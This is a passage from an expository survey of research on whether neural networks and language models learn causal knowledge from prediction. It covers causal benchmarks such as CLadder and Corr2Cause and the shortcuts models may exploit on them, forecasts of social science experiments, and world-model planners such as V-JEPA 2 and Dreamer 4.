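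Scientists cannot test every variable, so Lampinen and colleagues also examined whether an agent could learn which experiments to run. Only five of the ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue showed the agent which five. The expert experimented only on those. The researchers kept some sets of five out of the training data and tested the agent on them. It soon learned to experiment once on each relevant variable and on none of the others, and then used the results to reach its goal.

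### Explanations that separate confounded features

The second set of tasks used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent was rewarded for picking up the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature. It could first experiment with a magic wand. For example, it could turn one object into a square and pick it up, and if it got a reward, shape was the feature that mattered. In the final trial it had no wand and had to choose between an object with a unique colour, one with a unique shape and one with a unique texture.

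Agents trained on recordings of an expert learned to do this, even with combinations of features they had never seen. During training, they also had to predict short explanations of each result, such as that the reward was for a unique shape. Agents that did not have to predict explanations learned much less well.

Explanations also helped when the recordings were completely confounded. One object was unique in colour, shape and texture, and choosing it always earned a reward, so agents could not tell from the rewards alone which feature mattered. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and agents that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

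The explanations supplied information that the rewards could not, much as a reader could learn from a textbook whether severity came before treatment in the hospital example. But agents trained with the same rewards and different explanations behaved differently, so an agent trained this way would presumably follow a false explanation just as readily as a true one. It would need to experiment to find out that the explanation was wrong.

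### A language model with four examples

Lampinen and colleagues also turned the game into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example episodes in which the feature that earned the reward was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape. In the test, the third feature, texture, earned the reward. The researchers repeated this with each feature held out in turn.

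Chinchilla succeeded on the held-out feature when the examples included explanations of each result and step-by-step reasoning before the final choice. Either alone also helped, but less reliably. Without either, it could sometimes play new games involving the two familiar features but did not generalise to the held-out one.

The examples did show the expert experimenting on the held-out feature, always without a reward. When the expert instead stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right feature, the examples no longer showed any experiments on texture, which came last in its routine. Chinchilla then did much worse when texture was the answer.

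This is the least controlled of the experiments. The researchers invented the game, so Chinchilla could not have read the answer to any episode, but it had certainly read about colours, shapes and finding the odd one out. The researchers also chose the best of ten candidate prompts for each condition, using practice episodes with the two familiar features. The result shows that a model trained only on text can apply an experimental method to a new case when it has good examples. It does not show that the model would think of the method without them.

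### What the expert knew

Lampinen and colleagues' results depend on the data showing an expert intervening and on the agent being able to intervene at test time. Their expert also had no private information. It began each episode without knowing the answer and found it through experiments that are fully recorded in the data.

The expert in the prize-or-frog problem already knew where the prize was. Similarly, an expert who knew the causal graph in advance could skip the experiments and take the best action immediately. An agent that imitated this expert would also skip the experiments, but it would have to guess the best action because it wouldn't know the graph. The new results therefore do not remove the difficulty that Ortega and colleagues identified. Lampinen and colleagues accept that confounding remains a challenge, and expect that agents will develop more robust strategies if they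 also train by acting.

Scientific writing often nearly meets this third condition, because researchers usually run experiments when they do not know the result. But they also choose experiments based on hunches and earlier failures that their papers may not mention.

### Answering questions that no record covers

A system may also have to answer a new question using other people's experiments, without running its own. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to do this by predicting text.

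The researchers built every possible four-variable causal model of a simple kind, in which each variable is a weighted sum of the earlier ones, plus a constant and random noise. The four constants and six weights can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models, each with a four-letter code.

The training text was in a made-up language and contained two types of string. A data string gave a model's code, up to two interventions and one noisy set of results. An inference string gave a model's code, a counterfactual question about that model and the exact answer. For 1,000 of the models, the training text included only data strings.

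To answer a counterfactual question, the network has to infer the noise. Suppose V₂ equals V₁ plus noise, and on one occasion V₁ was 1 and V₂ was 1.2. The noise was 0.2, so if V₁ had been 3, V₂ would have been 3.2.

The network's average error was 0.016 on questions about the 1,000 held-out models and 0.017 on the rest, compared with more than 2.2 for always guessing the average. Its training data included no answers to counterfactual questions about the held-out models, so it must have learned what each of them was like from the data strings and combined this with a way of answering questions that it had learned from other models.

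Butkus and Kriegeskorte could also read many of a causal model's constants and weights from the network's activity, starting at about the fifth of its twelve layers. They did so more accurately than chance, though some much better than others. In one example, they altered this activity to represent an arrow from V₁ to V₂ that the real model lacked, and the network's answers changed to those that would be correct with the extra arrow. This is evidence that the network had a causal model and used it, which is more than Richens and Everitt's theorem guarantees.

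The task was easier than it may sound, however. In all 59,049 models, V₁ can affect V₂ but V₂ can never affect V₁, and so on down the list. The network never had to find out which way an arrow points. With the order fixed and no hidden common causes, even observational data would have been enough to identify each model. The counterfactual step is also simple in such models. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) proves that for a broad class of causal models, answering a counterfactual question reduces to transforming the observed values. If Y is βX plus noise, the formula is

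y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

where x and y are what happened, and y′ is what would have happened if X had been x′.

A network can learn to make reasonable predictions about interventions even when the directions of the arrows in the causal graph are unknown. *CAFE* (2026) describes a transformer trained on simulated causal models with many different graphs. Given observational data from a new system, one individual's record and a proposed intervention, the transformer predicts what would have happened to that individual under the intervention. Several graphs may fit the data equally well, so it gives a probability for each possible outcome instead of a single answer.

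In the two-lamp example, a network trained on equal numbers of the three wirings would estimate a 63% chance that Y is lit after someone switches X on, which is the average of 90%, 50% and 50%. This is a reasonable estimate for someone who does not know the wiring, but it is wrong for all three wirings and depends on how often each one appeared in the simulations.

### What the order of words reveals

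A language model reads text in order, which could help it find the direction of causation. In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) studied how tokens (words or parts of words) depend on the tokens before them. They proved that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model of these dependencies if the sequences meet standard causal assumptions. Order helps because it can rule out a reversed causal chain that would produce the same data.

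Rushing and Gomez-Lavin then trained transformers on artificial sequences to test whether the models learned the statistical patterns these algorithms need, such as which tokens become independent once others are known. The transformers learned these patterns by learning which continuations were more likely than others, rather than their exact probabilities.

These results concern what causes one token to follow another, not what causes the events that the text describes. A sentence can mention an effect before its cause, as in "the patient died after years of smoking". Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* that a language model could confuse the order in which a text mentions events with their causal order.

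Researchers further trained Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on statements about fictional events, such as "event1 preceded event2", then asked it which events caused which. When every training statement mentioned the cause first, the model identified the cause in 93% of questions that also mentioned it first, but in only 2% of those that mentioned it second. It had learned little beyond which event name came first in a sentence.

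Rewording even a tenth of the statements so that the order varied made the model rely less on this shortcut. It then made the more familiar mistake of assuming that if one event came before another, the first must have caused the second. The model could correctly rule out a later event as the cause of an earlier one, but it struggled to infer a cause from statements such as "if event1 had not happened, event2 would not have happened". Larger versions did no better.

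Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network did much better than Llama 2 at combining different kinds of statement, probably because it was trained on both data and worked answers for more than 58,000 models, which gave it many chances to learn how the two relate. Llama 2 had to rely on its earlier training on ordinary text for the connection between counterfactuals and causes.

When the order of symbols doesn't show which one is the cause, a network may learn to reason about the cause without learning that it is a cause. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained tiny transformers on groups of three symbols in random order, with one symbol standing for a cause and the other two for its effects. They used three sets of symbols, in which each effect matched its cause 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. For one set, the training never required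 the network to predict the cause from both effects.

If each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 that the cause matches it, and two that agree give 16 to 1. Training on the other sets taught the networks to combine evidence this way, and they did so in the held-out case, though they gave two agreeing effects too little weight. When the researchers changed a network's internal estimate of the cause, its prediction of the missing effect changed as probability theory requires.

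As with the two lamps, the network could not learn from the data which variable was the cause, so a planner could not use its accurate predictions to work out what would happen if someone changed one of the effects.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a natural test of whether accurate prediction leads to an understanding of the underlying cause. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler accurately predicted planets' orbits by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also accounts for many other phenomena. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to test whether it would learn Newton's law of gravity.

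The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions, including in solar systems that were not in its training data.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and the network predicted the rest badly. They also trained it on forces from thousands of other solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and did not depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses,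 positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where networks almost always predicted legal moves. They trained the networks further on small sets of games with arbitrary labels, giving games that led to the same board the same label. A network that relied on the board should then have given matching labels to new games that led to the same board, but the networks often did not. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often made mistakes, but the incorrect board often allowed the same moves as the correct one. The networks seemed to represent what they needed to predict the next move, but not the rest of the board.

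This differs from Kenneth Li and colleagues' finding that an Othello network had an internal record of the board and used it to predict moves. The two findings can both be true, because a network may have a record of the board without relying on it when it learns a new task. Learning to predict moves also helped with some other tasks. In Vafa and colleagues' tests, a transformer first trained to predict moves and then trained to judge which player had more pieces was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

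*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens without encoding that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found that the network had only a rough map of space, which would make it hard to calculate distances and therefore forces.

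They trained new networks on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and adding noise so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. These networks predicted well, but what they learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With a hundred positions, a network's activity represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With two positions, it represented the force better than the shape.

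The reason is fairly simple. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given the last two positions already has the first two terms, so it only has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

The network given a hundred positions predicted more accurately, because fitting a long curve averages out noise, but it represented the force less well. This is a problem for the idea that a system will discover causes if it just predicts well enough. The two methods are almost interchangeable for an undisturbed planet. If a collision pushed the planet into a new orbit, a network that used the last two positions could adjust almost at once, but one that used a hundred would still be fitting its curve partly to the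 old orbit. Liu and colleagues suspect that knowing the mechanism matters in such unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

Their remedy also relied on knowing the laws in advance. They limited the network to two positions because Newton's laws require only two. Someone studying a system with unknown laws would not know how much history to allow.

### Looking for causal graphs inside predictors

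If networks trained on prediction learn causal structure, researchers might be able to extract it. In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast several variables at once. At first, its weights seemed to show which variables influenced which, and adding data from interventions seemed to help their method much more than it helped a standard statistical one.

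Most of this disappeared with better controls. A plain linear model revealed the structure as well or better. On a standard simulated system with known links, an older statistical method scored 0.99 and the network 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 60% of the apparent benefit of interventions came from having more data. The rest vanished when the interventions held a variable at a fixed value, as do(X = x) does. Some benefit remained when the interventions instead replaced the variable with fresh random noise at every step, but an older statistical method gained even more from these interventions.

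By contrast, Math and Lienhart argue in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph* that networks trained to predict the next event implicitly learn which events are independent given other events. They use such a network, without retraining it, to look for causes in a single long record, such as a vehicle's fault log.

The two findings are compatible because a network's predictions can contain information about independence even if nobody can read a causal graph directly from its weights. But to infer causes from independence, researchers also need assumptions about hidden factors, such as the timer that might drive both lamps.

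### How far the results extend

The experiments suggest that a network can learn causal knowledge from passive data when its training task requires it. Lampinen and colleagues' agents had to predict what an expert would do after a series of experiments, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network had to predict the results of interventions. A network that ignored causes would have done badly at either task. The orbit network could predict the motion of undisturbed planets without knowing anything about forces, and apparently it learned to do so. Nobody has tested this explanation by training one network on undisturbed orbits and an otherwise identical network on orbits where something pushes the planets.

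It also isn't clear how well the successes would carry over to larger systems. Lampinen and colleagues' agents needed recordings from hundreds of graph structures to handle new graphs with five variables. Five variables can form 29,281 causal graphs, and ten can form more than four billion billion. Any training set could cover only a negligible share of the ten-variable graphs, far smaller than with five. The tests with ten variables avoided most of this difficulty, because only five mattered at a time and a cue identified them.

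The artificial worlds were also easier to learn about than real ones in other ways. Their causal graphs had no feedback loops, whereas in an economy prices and demand affect each other. In Lampinen and colleagues' worlds, experiments also carried no penalty and did no harm, and the agent saw the results at once. A real agent may have to wait months for a result, or may damage the system it is studying.

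Ordinary text covers far more kinds of system than any of these experiments did, which should help a language model learn general methods. But it is also less complete, because people often leave out why they tried something and are less likely to publish experiments that failed. Chinchilla did much worse when its examples left out failed experiments, so this gap may limit how well a model can learn to experiment by reading.

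## What current language models know about the effects of actions

Researchers who train a small network on an artificial world know all of its training data, but they don't have this information for a commercial language model, so they have to rule out recall in some other way. Some tests check whether a model can calculate the effect of an action from a written description. Others check whether it can predict the result of a real experiment, or find causes by running its own experiments.

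### Calculating effects from a description

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark, contains yes-or-no questions about all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item has a causal graph, a query, a program that computes the answer, and a template that turns everything into ordinary language.

The hospital example would make a typical item. The text would say that severity affects both treatment and recovery, and that treatment affects recovery. It would then give seven probabilities: the recovery rates in the four groups, the share of severe cases, and how often doctors treated severe and mild patients. The question would be whether giving the drug increases the chance of recovery. A full solution uses the back-door adjustment to get a 72.5% chance with the drug and 55% without it, so the answer is yes.

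Models do not need to know facts about the world to answer such questions. The CLadder paper replaced the nouns with nonsense words, and scores hardly changed. But a model could have learned patterns in the questions themselves. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by generating 9,866 new questions with the CLadder program. They gave the questions to language models and trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as a question's length and the first few numbers in it.

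| | All questions | Counterfactuals with certain outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, answering directly | 84.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% |

Guessing would score 50%. The random forest has no causal knowledge, but it beat every model that answered without reasoning. In the hospital item, if the text listed the mild patients first, a reader could compare the first two recovery rates, 80% and 95%, and answer yes without any adjustment. Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two rates gives the correct answer to nearly all of CLadder's questions about average effects. For one type of question, the correct answer depends only on whether it contains a "not".

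Language models may have learned these patterns from the many copies of CLadder online. When Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on 2,000 published CLadder questions, all four scored above 80% on the new questions, up from between 52% and 64%. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as one with 32 billion. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being asked to.

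They then deleted the causal graph and background conditions from the questions, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They conclude that the models are probably using shortcuts rather than reasoning about causes.

The deletions are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that normally uses the graph would also do well without it, because comparing the recovery rates is still the most sensible guess. Some questions can also be answered without numbers. For example, if two variables are connected only through a common effect, changing one does not change the other, whatever the probabilities are.

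The table's right-hand column also counts against the shortcut explanation. It covers questions like Pearl's firing-squad story, in which the causes determine the outcome with certainty. The random forest did no better than guessing on these, but the two models that reasoned before answering got more than 93% right. They either worked out the answers or had learned some pattern that the random forest's features did not capture.

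One result from Clarke and colleagues supports the second possibility. On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, every commercial model scored about 50%, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. But the random forest, trained only on CLadder, used surface features to score 79% on CounterBench, so CounterBench may not be a clean test of causal reasoning either. CLadder scores have risen a lot since 2023, but it is unclear how much of the rise comes from better causal reasoning.

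### Inferring causes from correlations

Unlike CLadder, which supplies the causal graph, Corr2Cause tests what models can infer about the graph from correlations. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* A simple item might have only three variables, A, B and C, where A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The hypothesis to be judged is that A directly causes C. This is valid for the same reason that anxiety and weight had to be causes of blood pressure in Papineau's example.

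Suppose instead that all three variables correlate, but A and C are independent once B is known. The claim that A directly causes B is now invalid, because the facts also fit graphs in which B causes A. A claim counts as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the facts. The letters don't stand for anything real, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are right with the share of valid items it identifies. A program that called every item valid would score 26. GPT-4 scored 29, and the best of the seventeen models that Jin and colleagues tested scored 33. Only about 15% of the items are valid, so a program that called every item invalid would be right about 85% of the time, while GPT-4 was right 65% of the time.

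Training on 200,000 examples raised the best score to 95, but the high scores depended on how the problems were written. That model's score fell to 55 when Jin and colleagues reworded the proposed relations. A version of GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 when they reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y.

Models that reason before answering do much better without any training on the task. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave them a prompt that outlined the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of correlated variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or once other variables are known. It then finds cases like the first example, where two independent causes share an effect, and uses them to work out the direction of as many other links as possible.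 With this prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 and DeepSeek-R1 65. Giving each stage its own prompt raised the scores to 84 and 80.

Both models were almost perfect at finding the links and the shared effects, and made most of their mistakes in the later stages. Corr2Cause had been public for two years, so the models may have seen some of its answers. But those answers cover only whether a proposed relation is valid, not the links that the models found along the way, so it is hard to see how they could have produced those links from memory.

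The prompt told the models which method to use, so the results show that they can follow a causal discovery procedure on small, invented systems, but not that they would choose the right procedure themselves. The premises also state exactly which variables are independent and rule out hidden causes, whereas a planner working from records has to estimate which variables are independent and can rarely be sure that there are no hidden causes.

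### Predicting the results of experiments

Asking a model to predict the result of a real randomised experiment is a more direct test of whether it knows the effects of actions. The model needs some interventional knowledge to do this, wherever that knowledge came from.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments measured 476 treatment effects on 105,165 people. The experimenters had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked.

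Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to the materials in each experimental condition, and used the difference in simulated responses between conditions as the predicted effect. For example, if 54% of simulated people supported a policy after reading a message and 50% supported it without the message, the predicted effect would be an increase of four percentage points. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and human forecasters did no better.

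Some of these experiments could have been described in GPT-4's training data. A later version of the study, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar and published in Nature as *large language models can predict results social science experiments*, reports that the correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 could not have recalled those results. Its training data may have included similar findings, such as how people usually react to a message from their own party, but a planner would need GPT-4 to apply familiar findings to new cases in this way.

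The method uses no causal graph. It predicts a person's response from a description of the person and what they have read, then changes only what they have read. This is conditional prediction with the action as an input. It avoids confounding because the researchers, not the simulated people, decide who reads what. The result therefore supports the view that good conditional prediction can be enough, at least for a model whose training text contains a great deal about how people react.

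Predicted effects can correlate highly with the real ones and still be the wrong size. If a model doubled every effect, its predictions would still correlate perfectly with the truth. The published study found that the predictions were systematically too large. A planner could still use them to choose the most persuasive of several messages. But if a campaign is worth its cost only when it raises support by at least three points, a planner that predicts four points when the real effect is two will waste money on it.

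The correlation also covers all 70 experiments together, so some of it may come from recognising that one experiment tested a stronger treatment than another, which is easier than ranking similar treatments within one experiment. The published study also included 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations for these were lower, but about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts.

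Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on a single large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's. So a model can write fluently about people and still have almost no ability to predict an experiment like this one. GPT-4 might not match the experts as closely on other experiments.

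Field experiments test what people do in real settings, not how they answer a survey. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics. Results were weaker on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Well-known economics experiments are widely discussed online, so any that appeared before a model's training cut-off may be in its training data and are a poor test of prediction.

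Language models seem to be worse at predicting how causes combine than at predicting the effect of a single cause. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, which are the average effects of changing one factor, but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a discount might attract new customers but do nothing for regular ones. A planner has to account for interactions to decide whom to offer the discount, or to predict what happens if it changes two things at once. Memorisation probably does not explain the successes entirely, because a model that had memorised the published results should have reproduced the interactions too.

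All of these experiments are about people, and people write constantly about what influences them. The results are weaker evidence of what language models know about machines, cells or private software, because the relevant effects may not appear in the training text.

### Experiments that a model chooses

A planner in an unfamiliar environment has to discover causes itself because it cannot rely on what others have written. Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that common ways of training language models cannot teach them to discover causes from observational descriptions, but that models can succeed by querying the results of interventions.

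Their theorem concerns predictors that score an answer by its similarity to things they have learned. Let δ be how far the similarity of two competing answers falls short of 1. The difference between their scores is then at most

Bκ√(2δ)

where B limits the size of the predictor's weights and κ the size of its internal representations. If Bκ is 1 and δ is 0.02, the scores can differ by at most 0.2. If δ falls to 0.0002, they can differ by at most 0.02. Descriptions of large causal graphs can be almost identical even when the graphs differ in an important way. Roy and Parbhoo conclude that such a predictor will find it harder to tell them apart as the number of variables grows.

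This is true of predictors of that kind, but language models may not be among them. The theorem assumes that training barely changes how a network represents its inputs, whereas real networks can learn representations that are highly sensitive to small differences in wording. Roy and Parbhoo's illustration is also mistaken. They say a chain (A affects B, and B affects C) needs a different label from a fork (B affects both A and C), but the two graphs fit exactly the same correlations, so Corr2Cause gives them the same label.

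In their alternative method, a language model proposes several causal graphs that might fit a description. A separate program finds a question to which the graphs imply different answers, such as whether C would change if someone set A. The model answers, and the program uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the graphs that match the answer. The calculation assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, so each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the matching graphs by nine. The method raised the F1 score of GLM-5.1, a reasoning model, from 34 to 93 on Corr2Cause.

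However, the "interventions" in this procedure are only questions to the same model, which has no information beyond the original description. If the description fits both the chain and the fork, the correct answer to the question about C is that it can't be determined, and a confident yes or no would be a guess. The improvement more likely comes from splitting a hard question into easier ones, as Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar did with their four prompts. They got a score of 66 from o3-mini even with a single prompt, so GLM-5.1's starting score of 34 may partly reflect how Roy and Parbhoo asked the question.

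Roy and Parbhoo also built a harder benchmark with up to 24 variables, on which GLM-5.1 was 83% accurate with their method. The correct answer to every question is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

Agents can make real interventions in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. *Causal MAS* (Bazgir, Habibdoust and colleagues, 2025) describes ADAM, an agent that uses a language model to work out which items each action requires. The language model first guesses the required items from records of what each action used up and produced. The agent then removes an item and tries the action again.

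Suppose the agent makes a pickaxe while carrying wood, sticks and a flower. If it always carries a flower, it cannot tell from its records whether the flower is necessary. It can find out by throwing the flower away and trying again. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned this method from recordings, with a language model suggesting what to test.

Recall is a serious problem here, because the internet is full of guides to Minecraft. A language model could know that a pickaxe needs no flower before the agent has tried anything. The agent's own tests would correct a false memory, but if the memories are mostly right, its success is weak evidence that it could cope with an unfamiliar world. Changing the game's recipes would make a better test, since a model that relied on recall would start with false beliefs and have to discover the new rules.

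### What reinforcement learning adds

Most of these tests were meant to show what a model can learn from text, but developers also train recent models by reinforcement learning, often on tasks where the model runs code or uses other tools. If such a model can predict what a change to a program will do, it may have learned this from text or from making thousands of such changes during training.

GPT-4's forecasts are therefore more useful evidence of what a model can learn from reading than the results of newer models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 mainly to predict text, and then on people's ratings of its answers, before reinforcement learning on tasks with tools became common. It is unlikely to have learned the effects of political messages by trying them out.

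In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 language models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. Each question described a random causal model of ten yes-or-no variables, including all the probabilities, and asked for a probability after an observation, after an intervention, or in a counterfactual case. Four fifths of the reward depended on getting the answer right to within about 0.01, and the rest on giving it in the right format. The causal models in the test were new, so recall could not help.

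Lu and colleagues compared this with supervised training to give the correct answer directly. For the two larger models, reinforcement learning worked better on questions about observations and interventions. With it, they made fewer calculation mistakes and were less likely to confuse an intervention with an observation, the error that would mislead a planner. The smallest model did not benefit. It rarely reasoned correctly to begin with, so it seldom earned the reward for a right answer, and by the end of training it had stopped working through the problems.

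Questions about interventions were easier than questions about observations when the causal model was supplied, because predicting the effect of setting a variable only requires calculating forwards, while an observation also requires working back to its likely causes. The ladder of causation ranks questions by the knowledge they require, but every question here came with all the causal knowledge needed to answer it. The training therefore improved the models' use of causal knowledge, not their ability to acquire it.

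On Lu and colleagues' counterfactual questions, reinforcement learning did worse than supervised training for models of every size. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found the opposite for models trained on questions about code. Models trained by reinforcement learning to say what a program would have done with a different input also improved at counterfactual word problems, while the gains from supervised training did not carry over. Tracing a short program may simply be easier than answering Lu and colleagues' questions, which could involve up to thirty relevant quantities.

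*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) reports a much larger gain. A 14-billion-parameter model initially scored 27% on a benchmark of causal calculations. Brief supervised training raised its score to 51%, and reinforcement learning on 3,500 questions raised it to 93.5%. OpenAI's o3 scored 55% without special training on these questions.

Clarke and colleagues object that Chen and colleagues did not show whether the model had learned to reason or had picked up shortcuts. The same kind of generator did produce the training and test questions. But a correct answer had to give a probability to four decimal places, which a model could not get just by noticing which of two numbers was larger. When another model reworded the questions, the two best training methods still averaged 86%.

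Some of the gain may have come from learning the benchmark's mistakes. In the example Chen and colleagues print, an outcome has a 44% chance when traffic congestion is low and a 5% chance when it is high. The question is whether, in cases of low congestion, the outcome would have been more likely if congestion had been high. The correct answer is no, but the answer key has yes. If other questions of this type have the same fault, a model that reasons correctly will lose marks until it is trained to match the key. This would help explain why o3 scored only 30% on this type of question but 84% on average effects.

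Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar compared Llama-3.3-70B with a version further trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They tested about 100 Corr2Cause items on which the original model had made at least one mistake in finding the links, and the retrained model made no such mistakes. It took an average of 66 small steps per item, constantly checking its work and returning to links it had already considered. But it was far from perfect at finding the links across the whole benchmark, so the sample exaggerates the difference.

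In all of these comparisons, the models trained on written problems and never received the result of an action in an environment. They improved by practicing how to use information already in the question. A coding agent, by contrast, changes a program during training, runs it and receives the result. To test what that kind of training adds, researchers could give the same model an unfamiliar system to experiment on before and after it learned to use tools. If its experiments were equally informative both times, it had probably learned from text how to investigate.

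## Planners built on learned models, with and without causal structure

Engineers have also tested these ideas by building planners on learned models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same distinction as LeCun between models that only predict how scenes develop and models that also take an action as input. Video is plentiful but rarely includes a record of the actions, such as which keys a player pressed. So engineers often train a model on a lot of plain video and then on a smaller amount of data with actions.

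A planner can use the resulting model to search through possible actions each time it has to act, as Meta's V-JEPA 2 does, or it can learn a policy beforehand by training inside the model, as Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 does.

### A robot arm that searches for actions

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict a compressed description of the missing parts rather than every pixel. The network learned a lot about how things move, but its predictions at this stage "do not directly take into account the causal effect of actions".

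They then froze this network and trained a second one, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the next description from the current one and an action. This training used less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm operated by remote control. The video included failed attempts, and the researchers gave the network no labels for the task or for whether an attempt succeeded.

To plan, the system looks for the action whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the desired result. It draws 800 candidate actions at random, keeps the best ones, draws new candidates around those, and repeats this ten times, making 8,000 predictions in about 16 seconds. The robot performs the chosen action, takes a new picture and plans again.

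Assran and colleagues tested the system on robots in two labs absent from the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, which learned by behavioural cloning, first from more than a million recorded robot movements and then from the same source of robot video.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
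| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

In the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave both systems pictures of two intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup, so they had done part of the planning themselves. Assran and colleagues write that longer plans are difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

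The model did not have to be very accurate, because the robot looked again after every movement. In one test, the best movement according to the model was in the right direction but only about half the correct distance, and the robot could still reach its target. The researchers also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, since larger ones were rare in the training data and the model predicted them less reliably.

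V-JEPA 2-AC has no causal graph, but by the full-observation proof given earlier, its predictions can still be interventional if no unobserved factor influenced both the operators' actions and the results. This condition plausibly holds here. The operators' intentions were not in the model's input, but an intention to move a cup affects the cup only through the arm's movements, which were. The condition would be harder to meet if each "action" were something broad, like "tidy the table".

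### Practising inside a model of Minecraft

Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft from recordings alone, without interacting with the game before it was tested. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of video from paid players, with every mouse movement and key press recorded. They first trained a world model to predict what would appear on the screen after each action. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and improved it by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

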